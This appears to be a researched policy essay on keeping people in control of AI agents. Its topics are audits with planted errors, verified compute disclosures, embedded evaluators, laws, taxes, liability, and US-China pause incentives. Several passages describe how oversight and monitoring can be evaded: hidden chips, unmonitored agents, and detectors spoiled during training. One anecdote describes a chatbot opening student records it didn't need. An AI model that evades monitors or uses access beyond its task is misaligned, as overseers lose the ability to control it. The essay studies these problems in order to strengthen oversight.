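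The share of decisions that reviewers overturn is hard to interpret when errors are rare. Under some official guidance, people's decisions should count as automated if they agree with an algorithm too often. But if the broker's agents get one booking in 12,000 badly wrong, perfect reviewers would overturn one every ten days, while reviewers who approved everything would overturn none. An inspector might need months of records to tell them apart. Requiring a certain overturn rate would be worse, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting sound bookings. And as Green points out, a high rate may only mean that people are replacing good decisions with bad ones.

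Planted errors avoid much of this difficulty because the inspector knows which bookings are wrong. Airports similarly project images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. Suppose an inspector adds 20 bad bookings to the queue, keeps them from going out to truckers, and passes any broker whose reviewers catch at least 12. Reviewers who catch 80% of errors will pass 99% of the time, and reviewers who catch 40% will pass only about 6% of the time. If inspectors test a fifth of all brokers each year, a broker with the weaker reviewers has about a 19% chance of failing that year. In the ten-firm example, a penalty of just over 16 would then deter such a broker.

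A broker could game this test too. Reviewers may learn what planted errors look like, or managers may warn them when an inspection is under way. The broker could also have a second AI system mark suspicious bookings for the reviewers to reject. A reviewer who just obeyed a system as good as Anthropic's automated check would pass easily. Customers would be well protected, but the reviewer would contribute nothing. To detect this, the inspector could switch the second system off for part of the test.

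An inspector could also pose as a customer and order something no careful person would approve, such as vaccines shipped in an unrefrigerated truck. The broker wouldn't have to cooperate, though a good AI agent might refuse the order before a human reviewer saw it.

People overseeing a system need to be able to stop it as well as catch its errors. An inspector could test this by ordering a halt at an unannounced time and recording how long the agents take to stop. The broker might pass by stopping the agents on its own computers while a supplier's agents keep booking trucks for it. The ability to stop the agents is also of little use if nobody dares to use it. The broker's agents handle 150 bookings an hour during an eight-hour day. If booking by hand takes 15 minutes, five reviewers could manage only 20 an hour, so stopping the agents would halt most of the business. A useful drill would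 last long enough to show whether the broker could cope without them.

Reviewers may also hesitate to overrule an AI system because they fear doing so could hurt their careers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that staff with throughput targets face no career penalty for overriding the system. Payroll records could show whether reviewers who often overrule the system earn smaller bonuses, although a manager can discourage them without leaving a record.

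These tests suit a firm that approves bookings one at a time. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that manages a researcher's correspondence, handling dozens of messages an hour. Approving each action would defeat the purpose of having the agent, and reviewing overall patterns would be too coarse. The paper proposes that the researcher set rules beforehand, including when the agent must stop and ask, then read its logs and revise the rules.

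An inspector who counted approvals would fail this researcher, who may have more control than a broker's tired reviewers do. A fairer test would be to create a situation in which the agent is supposed to ask, and see whether a person answers sensibly. The inspector could also check whether anyone had changed the rules after reading the logs. But a firm that wanted to avoid interruptions could write rules so loose that the agent never had to ask.

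### Counting chips instead

Computing power, or compute, is much easier to check than human attention. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a United Nations brief on verifying AI agreements, notes that compute is measurable and that few companies have enough of it to build the most capable models. Inspectors have no comparable unit for measuring human judgement, which is spread across every firm that uses AI.

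The AI Futures Project has proposed a way to use this advantage, called verified compute allocation disclosures. In Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, the proposal has three steps. A company logs every job on its chips, classifies the jobs by purpose, and publishes the share of compute that each purpose receives. An independent auditor verifies the figures. Anything that helps make AI more capable counts as capabilities research, even if it also makes AI safer. The company would then move compute from that category to others, as in this example:

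| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Systems that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15% on capabilities work, starting in January 2027, would delay by a year an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use that time to set up something more durable. They say they aren't very confident in any particular detail.

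Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost every rule for slowing AI needs such checks, including rules that don't mention compute. A company can cheat by misleading auditors about what its known chips are doing, or by using chips they don't know about. For example, it could monitor its AI agents on the known chips but not on the hidden ones. To verify Anthropic's promise not to use a new model in capabilities research for 14 days, an auditor would have to confirm that no research job was running it on any of the company's chips. The auditor would also have to confirm that researchers weren't using the model through the version sold to customers.

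Some of this checking may be possible from outside the chip. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the electric current drawn by a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI. Kimpson trained a detection program on the current drawn while the chip was idle or answering queries, the permitted uses. The program then flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows in which the chip was training a model, even against five methods of disguising the training. In a test of continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds.

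The program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. That is excellent for one chip, but an inspector who monitored 10,000 chips separately at the same rate would get more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. An operator could also cheat at the start by secretly training a model while the program is learning what permitted work looks like. The program may then miss hidden training later. A broker could similarly spoil the inspector's planted-error test by bringing in its best reviewers for the week of the visit. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools aren't ready to deploy.

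Even a perfect compute disclosure would show little about human control. The logs list the user behind each job, which could help an auditor estimate how much research AI agents start by themselves, but a person's name on a job doesn't prove that the person decided to run it. A company could keep capabilities research below 15% and still let agents make every decision about that research.

Moving compute to customers could even make the brokers' problem worse. In the example, customers' share of compute rises from 19% to 51%, which would probably make AI agents cheaper to run. A broker that still paid for reviewers would then face rivals whose costs had fallen further.

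### Evaluators inside the company

Someone who works inside a company can see things that meters don't record. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why outsiders who test only a finished model miss much. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Other risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to a warning.

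Anthropic has gone furthest in admitting outsiders. It announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR had already been studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the result. METR spent eleven weeks at the company with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to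 the most important parts of model training without people, which no compute disclosure could have shown.

Access also let METR disagree with Anthropic on substance. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models had been low in mid-July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

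However, Anthropic controlled what METR could check and publish. Partway through, it dropped a planned examination of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. That split is close to the figure that Larsen and Dean want every company to disclose.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its employees have social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has been open about such conflicts of interest. It took no payment from Anthropic, and when a team member received and declined a job offer from the company, a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. These steps are a decent answer to the concern about independence, but they don't address the one about authority, and the dropped examination supports Gyges on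 that point. A legal requirement to admit evaluators, which Amodei has proposed, could help if it also stopped companies from choosing what evaluators may examine.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but points out that they provide less than the employee-level access Altman promised in September. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to confirm or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. A claim such as "a person approves every change to our monitoring system" would suit this method well, because an evaluator could test it by trying to make a change without approval.

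### Secrets, security and cost

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some of this information private. Anthropic says that compute and training details are commercially sensitive, and that other material could help people misuse its models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers. The usual reply is that evaluators can see the secrets and publish only their conclusions. METR could do that, and could also disclose that evidence had been redacted and which findings depended on it.

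But a rival deciding whether to slow down has to trust METR's judgement, since it can't examine the evidence itself. Secrecy is less of an obstacle for freight brokers, because a broker can report that its reviewers caught 16 of 20 planted errors without revealing anything about prices or customers.

Inspectors also create a security risk, because each person with access gives thieves and spies another way in. Sensors like Kimpson's reduce that risk, since they read a chip's current without touching its software. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects further research to reduce the security concerns and the cost, but sees severe political obstacles to detailed checks on AI in weapons. An army would have to let outsiders examine equipment it relies on in a war. An enemy who knew how long officers took to approve a strike could plan an attack around the delay.

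The cost depends on how much an inspector needs to learn. METR's study took about 27 weeks of one person's work. The same effort at each of 1,000 freight brokers would occupy more than 500 people for a year, which might cost more than the oversight is worth. A test with planted errors is much cheaper. If each test took two days, two full-time inspectors could test 200 of the brokers each year. They would learn whether reviewers notice a wrong price, but probably not whether a manager would listen to a reviewer who objected to a profitable, legal load.

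## Can law make oversight cost every competitor the same?

A law could require every freight broker to have a person approve each booking. The first broker would go on paying its five reviewers, but its rivals would have to pay theirs too, so none of them could win customers by cutting reviewers. In the ten-firm example, each firm gets 10 under such a law and 0 without it. A contract signed by all ten firms would have the same effect, but unlike a law, it would fail if any one of them refused to sign.

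Most laws don't cover every firm, though. Some firms may be abroad or too small for the rule to apply. If the law binds eight of the ten firms and the other two drop oversight, each of the eight gets 8 − 4 × 2/9 = 7.11, and each of the two gets 8 + 4 × 8/9 = 11.56. The eight are still far better off than with no law. But if one of them escapes the law, perhaps by moving its head office, its payoff rises from 7.11 to 10.11, and the seven still bound get 5.67. The firm gains 3 by escaping, the same amount it would have gained by dropping oversight if there were no law.

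Lawmakers can prevent much of this by applying the rule to everyone who sells in their market, wherever the seller is based, as the European Union's AI Act does. A broker that moved its office abroad would have to give up its European customers to escape the rule. The approach does less to help a European broker that bids for loads in Brazil, where its rivals may not have to pay for reviewers.

### Two pilots in the cockpit

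European airlines compete hard on price, but none can save money by flying a passenger jet with one pilot. EU rules require two pilots on every commercial jet flight and on any commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025, *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*).

Cockpit crews used to be larger. The De Havilland Comet of 1952 carried two pilots, a flight engineer and a radio operator who also navigated. According to ATI's *Single Pilot Commercial Aircraft* (2019), the crew had fallen to three on a Boeing 747-300 in 1983 and two on an Airbus A350 in 2015. Regulators allowed those cuts as machines took over the work, so the rule has never protected every job in the cockpit.

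Manufacturers now want to let one pilot sleep during the cruise while the other flies alone. Long flights currently need three or four pilots so that two are always at the controls. Under the proposal, two pilots could take turns. Reuters reported in 2021 that Airbus and Cathay Pacific were working towards such flights and hoped to start in 2025. According to ATI, the original motive was money, but a possible shortage of pilots has since become a major one too.

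EASA, the EU's aviation safety regulator, commissioned research on whether this would be as safe as flying with two pilots awake. Rutten and colleagues drew on two simulator experiments, a survey and interviews with the industry, and concluded in June 2025 that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated". One reason was that they found no sensor that detects an incapacitated pilot as well as a colleague does, who notices within about 90 seconds on average. Another was that a pilot who has just woken up may think poorly for up to 35 minutes. In one simulated emergency, the lone pilot chose the wrong airport to divert to, and nobody corrected the mistake until the other pilot came back.

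They also expected the change to bring little economic benefit unless regulators let crews work longer hours, so the case for it would be weaker even if it were safe. But the manufacturers had not given them details of their planned systems, so the findings apply mainly to today's cockpits.

EASA responded by requiring new cockpit technology to prove its safety benefit on flights with two pilots before the agency will consider flights with one. It had already moved its decision from 2027 to 2030, as Goytia (2025) reported in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*. The two-pilot rule still stood in December 2026. That month, according to ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, cabin crew, engineers and other aviation workers joined a campaign by pilots' unions to keep the rule, while some airlines still backed the manufacturers.

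The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recently tightened a related rule. It used to grant exemptions that let specially trained pilots fly certain two-pilot Cessna Citation jets alone, but it withdrew them in September 2026. Godlewski (2026), in *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*, reports that the agency found "widespread noncompliance", including falsified training records, and denied or rescinded the exemptions of 13 of the 14 training providers. Citations with one pilot had twice the accident rate of those with two, but bad training may account for some of that difference, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a second pilot. The case does show how the strict conditions on an exemption can go largely unmet.

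The rule on airliners has probably lasted because an inspector can count pilots, and because pilots have strong unions with jobs to protect. Olson thought large groups need a separate reward for defending a shared good, and pilots have one in their wages. A broker's five reviewers have nothing comparable. The rule also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to remove a person. A similar law for freight would require the second broker to show that its agents cause no more harm unsupervised than they did with reviewers.

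But the airline has to prove safety. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, doubts that automation can ever make up for a missing pilot, whereas EASA leaves the possibility open. If a machine did the second pilot's job equally well, EASA could stop requiring the second pilot. A freight law built on the same test would stop requiring human oversight once the agents became reliable, just when brokers would lose their own reasons to keep it.

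### Taking the prize out of speed

A government can also let firms drop oversight but change the market so that they gain less by doing so. Stock trading offers an example, because traders have spent heavily on being faster than one another.

When news raises the value of a share, offers to sell it at the old price stay on the exchange for an instant. Fast traders race to buy at that price, and the traders who made the offers race to cancel them. Being a few millionths of a second faster is a positional gain, since the advantage disappears if everyone buys the same equipment.

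Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) measured these races in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*. In London, the average race lasted 79 microseconds (millionths of a second) and earned about £2, according to the summary in NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*. But races occurred about once a minute in the shares of each of the hundred largest companies, and made up about a fifth of all trading. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races act like a tax of about 0.5 basis points on trading, or £5 on a trade of £100,000, and that about $5 billion a year is at stake in the world's stock markets. Nobody can approve a trade in 79 microseconds, so a firm that required a person to approve each trade would lose every race.

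One proposed remedy is frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for a short period, say a tenth of a second, and then executes them all at a single price. A trader who is 10 microseconds faster than a rival benefits only if the news arrives in the last 10 microseconds before the auction, which would happen about one time in 10,000. Otherwise both orders arrive in time, and the two traders have to compete on price. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that a market design that ended the races would cut by 17% what investors pay to trade immediately.

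Taiwan's stock exchange ran auctions like this every five seconds until 23 March 2020, when it changed to continuous trading. Taiwan Stock Exchange's *Continuous trading was launched in the Taiwan capital market* (2024) gives efficiency and transparency as the aims. In Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022), the trading firm calls the change a clear success, with more than twice as many shares on offer and a smaller gap between buying and selling prices. Citadel Securities makes its living in continuous markets, however. Effective spreads, which measure what investors actually pay to trade, rose sharply on the day of the switch and stayed up. The switch also came at the start of the pandemic, so it can't settle whether the auctions were better for investors. (Some European exchanges run short auctions alongside continuous trading, which leaves traders free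 to choose the faster market.)

The websites where shippers post freight could copy the idea by holding all bids for half an hour and opening them together. A broker whose reviewers needed twenty minutes would then bid on equal terms with one that answered in four seconds. The rule would be easy to enforce, because the websites' software would apply it and no inspector would have to visit the brokers.

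A market rule that removes the advantage of speed would leave the rest of the gain from dropping oversight. In the ten-firm example, a firm that drops oversight gains 4 from competition and loses the 1 that its own oversight is worth to it, so the rule would have to cut the gain to below 1. If speed accounts for half of the 4, the gain falls only to 2, and each firm still does better by dropping oversight. The second broker, for instance, would still save five salaries. The rule would also make shippers with urgent loads wait.

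### What laws on AI require

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general rule on human oversight. Its Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much, override it and stop it. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with suitable training and authority. The law doesn't require a person to approve each decision, except in a few cases such as identifying people from biometric data, so a company can usually comply by having someone on the loop, who monitors the system and can intervene.

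No company has to comply yet. The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed it. For stand-alone systems, including those used in hiring, education, credit, policing and critical infrastructure, the new date is 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. For AI built into products such as medical devices, it is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association of leasing companies. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act that contains Article 14. Even after those dates, a freight broker's booking agent will probably fall outside the list of high-risk uses.

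Some American health insurance laws are narrower and stricter. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed doctor or other qualified clinician to make any decision to deny, delay or change care because it isn't medically necessary. Insurers may use AI to help with those decisions, and AI can still approve care automatically. The law therefore adds the cost of a clinician only to the decisions most likely to hurt a patient, and no insurer in the state can undercut its rivals by automating refusals.

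But a licensed doctor may not review a request carefully. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had turned down more than 300,000 payment requests in two months after software flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time. At five minutes each, the same requests would have taken 25,000 hours. If a law requires a doctor's decision but sets no minimum review time, insurers can still compete by cutting that time.

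The state laws on the most capable AI models don't regulate human oversight. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, and Illinois will add yearly independent audits from 2028. Amodei describes all three as transparency legislation in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. A developer could probably obey them while its AI agents approved one another's work, as long as it disclosed its procedures and met the reporting and audit rules.

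Laws are easier to pass when they don't restrict how developers compete. August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, proposes that developers register frontier models, report incidents by a legal deadline and let auditors examine systems that are still in testing, and points out that "None of them asks anyone to slow down." August, who audits AI systems, describes a university whose chatbot had begun opening students' personal records it didn't need. The engineers fixed it and kept no official record. If many organisations had to report near misses like this one, regulators would learn where unattended agents go wrong and could better decide which jobs need a person. Reporting alone wouldn't change what a firm gains by removing human oversight.

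Amodei wants the government to go beyond transparency and test powerful models before release, much as the FAA tests aircraft. But aviation regulators also decide how many pilots a plane must carry, and his testing proposal has no equivalent requirement for human oversight. Once a model passed, a freight broker could run it with nobody supervising it.

### Charging firms for dropping oversight

A government could tax firms that drop oversight instead of forbidding it. In the ten-firm example, a firm gains 3 by dropping oversight, so any tax above 3 makes keeping it the better choice, whatever the other nine do. All ten then keep oversight and get 10 each, and nobody pays the tax. A tax of 2.9 would be too low, and all ten would drop oversight and pay it.

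The charge has to be higher if firms also save wages. With a saving of 8, a firm gains 11 by dropping oversight, so a charge of 10 would raise money but not stop it. Economists would base the charge on the harm to others instead. A firm that drops oversight costs its nine rivals a combined 13, of which 9 is lost shared benefit and 4 is lost business. If it has to pay 13, it drops oversight only when it saves more than 10 in wages, which is also when the saving exceeds the group's total loss. A firm that saves 8 would therefore keep its reviewers, while one that saves 12 would let them go and pay the charge.

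That flexibility is the main advantage of a tax over a mandate, which would bind both firms. The tax's main weakness is that officials must estimate the harm, and nobody has measured what a society loses when one more firm stops needing people. If their estimate is too low and the firms are much alike, all of them drop oversight at once. A mandate avoids that danger but can force firms to keep people whose oversight is worth less than it costs.

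The most detailed argument for such a tax is about replacing workers and only indirectly about oversight. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models identical firms that each decide what share of their tasks to automate. A firm keeps everything it saves on wages, but the workers it lays off have less to spend, and every firm in the industry shares the lost sales.

Suppose ten firms compete under the values Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use in one of their illustrations. A worker costs 1 per task and AI costs 0.3, so automating a task saves 0.7. Laid-off workers recover 30% of their lost pay, so each automated task lowers workers' income by 0.7. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, so the industry loses 0.35 in sales. The firm that automates the task bears only a tenth of that loss, or 0.035. Each further task is harder to automate, and the extra cost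 equals the share of tasks already automated. A firm therefore stops when that share reaches 0.7 − 0.035, or 66.5%. If the ten firms decided together, they would count the whole loss and stop at 0.7 − 0.35, or 35%.

Automating 66.5% is a dominant strategy, so firms that foresee the damage do it anyway. Both workers and owners end up worse off than at 35%. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare six remedies:

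| Remedy | Effect on the excess automation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Reduces it | Laid-off workers earn and spend more |
| Giving workers a share of profits | Reduces it | Some of the profit comes back as sales |
| An agreement among some of the firms | Reduces it, if it holds | Members still ignore the sales that outsiders lose |
| Universal basic income | None | The payment is the same however much a firm automates |
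| A tax on profits | None | The most profitable choice stays the most profitable |
| A tax on each automated task | Removes it | The firm pays for the sales its rivals lose |

In this example, the tax needed is 0.315 per task, which equals the share of the lost sales that falls on the other nine firms. A law that capped automation at 35% would have the same effect in the model, because the firms are identical. Rival firms can't easily check how much each has automated, but a tax office can demand payroll and purchasing records. More capable AI makes the problem worse, because each firm then also expects to take sales from its rivals by producing more. These gains cancel out when every firm does it, but the tax still has to rise to offset the added incentive to automate.

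The result depends on laid-off workers earning less afterwards. If they moved to better-paid jobs, firms in the same model would automate too little, and the right policy would be to subsidize automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think lower earnings are more likely, since workers who lost their jobs in the past usually had large and lasting drops in earnings.

The model has no term for human agency, and a tax on automated tasks could fail to protect it. A broker could keep people to type in addresses, pay little tax, and leave every decision about prices and loads to its AI agents. To protect oversight, the government would have to tax bookings made without human approval, and its inspectors would again have to check whether anyone reads the bookings.

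### Courts and insurers

Liability works like a charge that a firm pays only after something goes wrong. In the version of the ten-firm example where a careless firm's accidents do damage of 5, spread equally across all ten, the firm still gains 2.5 by dropping oversight. If courts made it repay the 4.5 that the others lose, it would lose 2 instead. Courts wouldn't have to catch the firm every time, because making it repay about 56% of the others' losses on average would be enough to deter it.

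Making firms pay for the damage their AI causes is a good remedy while AI makes costly mistakes that a court can trace. If better AI cut the damage to a tenth, a firm that paid for all of it would still gain 2.5 by dropping oversight. Nobody can sue a broker for its small part in making people less necessary, because no single plaintiff has a loss that a court could measure.

Insurance replaces the risk of a rare, large loss with a regular premium. This matters most for firms too small to pay for the harm they could do. A broker worth $2 million that could cause a $50 million disaster can lose only its $2 million. If the law makes it buy insurance for the full amount, the insurer will want to know who oversees the broker's AI agents.

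But an insurer won't discount a premium by more than reviewers save it in claims. Once the first broker's agents are so reliable that its reviewers prevent only $150 of damage a day, the broker could hope for a discount of about $150 a day, and the reviewers would still cost $1,500.

### Who pays, and who takes the blame

Under a mandate, firms would pass most of that $1,500 on to customers. Spread over 1,200 bookings, the full amount is $1.25 each, which is little compared with the price of moving a truckload of goods. But the expense could grow. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite Bastani and Cachon's finding that giving people enough incentive to check AI well becomes prohibitively expensive as the AI becomes more reliable. In other fields, delay is the bigger problem. Amodei notes that a new drug typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory process, and fears that a system built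 for that pace would hold up treatments that AI helps to discover. If a rule sent every step of that work to a person, patients could die waiting. So there is a better case for requiring a person to approve a decision where waiting does little harm and that person's refusal could protect someone, as when an insurer wants to deny care, than for requiring it everywhere.

Rules can also protect established firms. If keeping the required records costs $1,000 a day, a broker with 1,200 daily bookings pays 83 cents for each, while a newcomer with 50 pays $20. Lawmakers can exempt small firms, as New York does by applying its law only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But an exempt broker, like the two firms outside the law in the ten-firm example, can use its savings to take customers from the others. Charging small firms less for inspections would help newcomers without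 letting them drop their reviewers.

The most serious objection is that firms may keep people on mainly to take the blame. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, had been looking at a phone. Drivers who have nothing to do for hours often stop watching, and Uber had put the driver in that position. Investigators also faulted Uber's safety practices, but prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. In 2023, the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

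A badly written mandate would create many more such jobs. A broker could hire one cheap reviewer for 1,200 bookings a day and point to that person's signature whenever a load spoiled. The law can discourage this by keeping the company liable for everything its reviewers approve and by limiting their workload, as aviation law limits pilots' flying hours. If no reviewer could approve more than 30 bookings an hour, the broker would again need to pay five reviewers, whether or not they read the bookings.

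## Can rival states agree to keep people in control?

A government can fine a freight broker that breaks a law on human oversight, but no government has authority over the United States and China. If both promised that officers would approve every air strike and one then stopped asking its officers, the other would have to enforce the promise itself, by complaining or retaliating.

Losing is also worse for a state than for a firm. When a broker falls behind, it closes and its staff look for other jobs, but a state that falls behind may lose a war. Fear of that outcome may lead its leaders to refuse a promise that would probably serve them well. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Russia had never joined it, and they no longer wanted to do without a weapon their neighbour could use.

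Armies also keep their methods secret. An inspector can test a broker's human reviewers by adding bad bookings to their queue, but no general would let a rival's inspector add false targets to a targeting system.

On the other hand, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and they expect to deal with one another for decades, so the threat of later retaliation should restrain them more than it would restrain brokers.

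### When a pause pays

Roussel and colleagues work out when two states would each choose a moratorium on superintelligence over a race to build it. (Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban.) Their model covers how states build AI and leaves out whether they keep people in their own decisions. It has four main variables:

- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the leading state is ahead.
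- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. Building superintelligence first and safely is worth 1, and coming second to a safe winner is worth 1 − *W*.
- The cost of uncontrolled AI, *C*, falls on both states, whichever of them loses control. If *C* is 3, a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good.
- Technological uncertainty, *σ* (sigma), reflects how little anyone knows about what it takes to build superintelligence. The higher it is, the more luck decides who wins.

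A state that pauses takes every precaution and runs no risk of its own. A state that races is faster, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control. Roussel and colleagues base this figure on surveys of AI researchers. If both states make the same choice, a state with a lead of Δ wins with probability 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−Δ/*σ*</sup>), which is 50% when they are level. A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by *e*<sup>0.15/*σ*</sup>. With *σ* at 0.1, it would beat an equal rival that pauses 82% of the time.

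The formulas give these payoffs for two level states when *W* is 1 and *σ* is 0.1:

| Cost of catastrophe, *C* | Both pause | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.03 | −0.19 | Assurance game |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Harmony |

Let *p* be a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice. If its rival pauses, the state does best to pause too when

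*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15)(1 − *e*<sup>−0.15/*σ*</sup>)(1 − *p*) − 1.

If its rival races, the state still does best to pause when

*C* ≥ (0.85*W*/0.15)(*e*<sup>0.15/*σ*</sup> − 1)(1 − *p*) − 1.

For the level states, these thresholds are 1.6 and 8.9. They would fall to 0.8 and 5.9 if losing the race mattered less (*W* = 0.7). Doubling *σ* to 0.2 instead would lower them to 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that raced alone would then win only 68% of the time, so it would gain less by cutting corners.

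A gap between the states changes the picture in a less obvious way:

| Leader's chance if both do the same | Both race | Only the leader pauses | Both pause or both race | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | *C* below 1.6 | – | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | *C* below 2.8 | – | 2.8 to 4.3 | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | *C* below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | – | Above 3.6 |

The trailing state is harder to persuade, because it would probably lose a careful race. A state with a big enough lead pauses even if its rival doesn't, since it will probably win anyway and has little to gain from taking risks.

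In this model, a state that pauses can still build superintelligence, only more slowly and without danger, so two evenly matched states that both pause each have an even chance of a safe win. If a pause instead meant that nobody built superintelligence, and each state still valued that outcome at 0.50, a state that broke the agreement would face no competitor and could expect 0.85 − 0.15*C*. It would then keep the agreement only if *C* were above 2.3, compared with 1.6 in the model. A real moratorium is therefore harder to sustain than the model implies.

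Roussel and colleagues argue that people increasingly see *C* as high. Their evidence includes a 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause, opinion polls, the Bletchley Declaration that 28 countries signed that year, and the new government institutes for AI safety. This is good evidence that researchers and the public are worried, but weaker evidence about the few people who would decide on a moratorium. They also note that a US government facing an election every four years may put its short-term interests first.

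### Would China pause?

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint in developing the most capable AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent disagrees. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He added that "nothing else matters" if China pulled ahead on AI.

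Bessent's first remark is consistent with the view that both countries would do best under mutual restraint. If *C* is 3, level states do best to pause together, but a state that is sure its rival will race should race too. The disagreement would then be about what China would do. His second remark is harder to reconcile with restraint, because a leader who thinks only staying ahead matters gives *C* almost no weight and would race even if China had verifiably stopped.

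Bessent has also said that China is probably many years behind in making its own AI chips. If he is right, a pause of a few months would be less risky for the United States than his first remark suggests, though a lead in chips doesn't guarantee an equal lead in AI models.

In public, China has recently sounded more eager to cooperate than the United States. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi Jinping urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent could still be right, because Xi gives up nothing by calling for coordination, and a country that is behind could benefit from slowing the leader down.

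A specific offer would be a better test, but its terms would matter. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. A speed limit that halved both countries' progress would do that. If China rejected that limit, Americans might conclude that China would never pause, when it had only refused to pause while behind.

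Others look for cooperation that demands less. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States has a security interest in AI safety even if it never trusts China, shares its models or slows down. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a pact that also wouldn't require trust, built on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. The first approach is easier because neither country has to give anything up. A pact with brakes could achieve more, but only if each country could make the other use them.

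### What Washington and Beijing have promised

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment about their own weapons in 2022, so the agreement mattered mostly because China joined. It was a statement of principle, without inspections or penalties.

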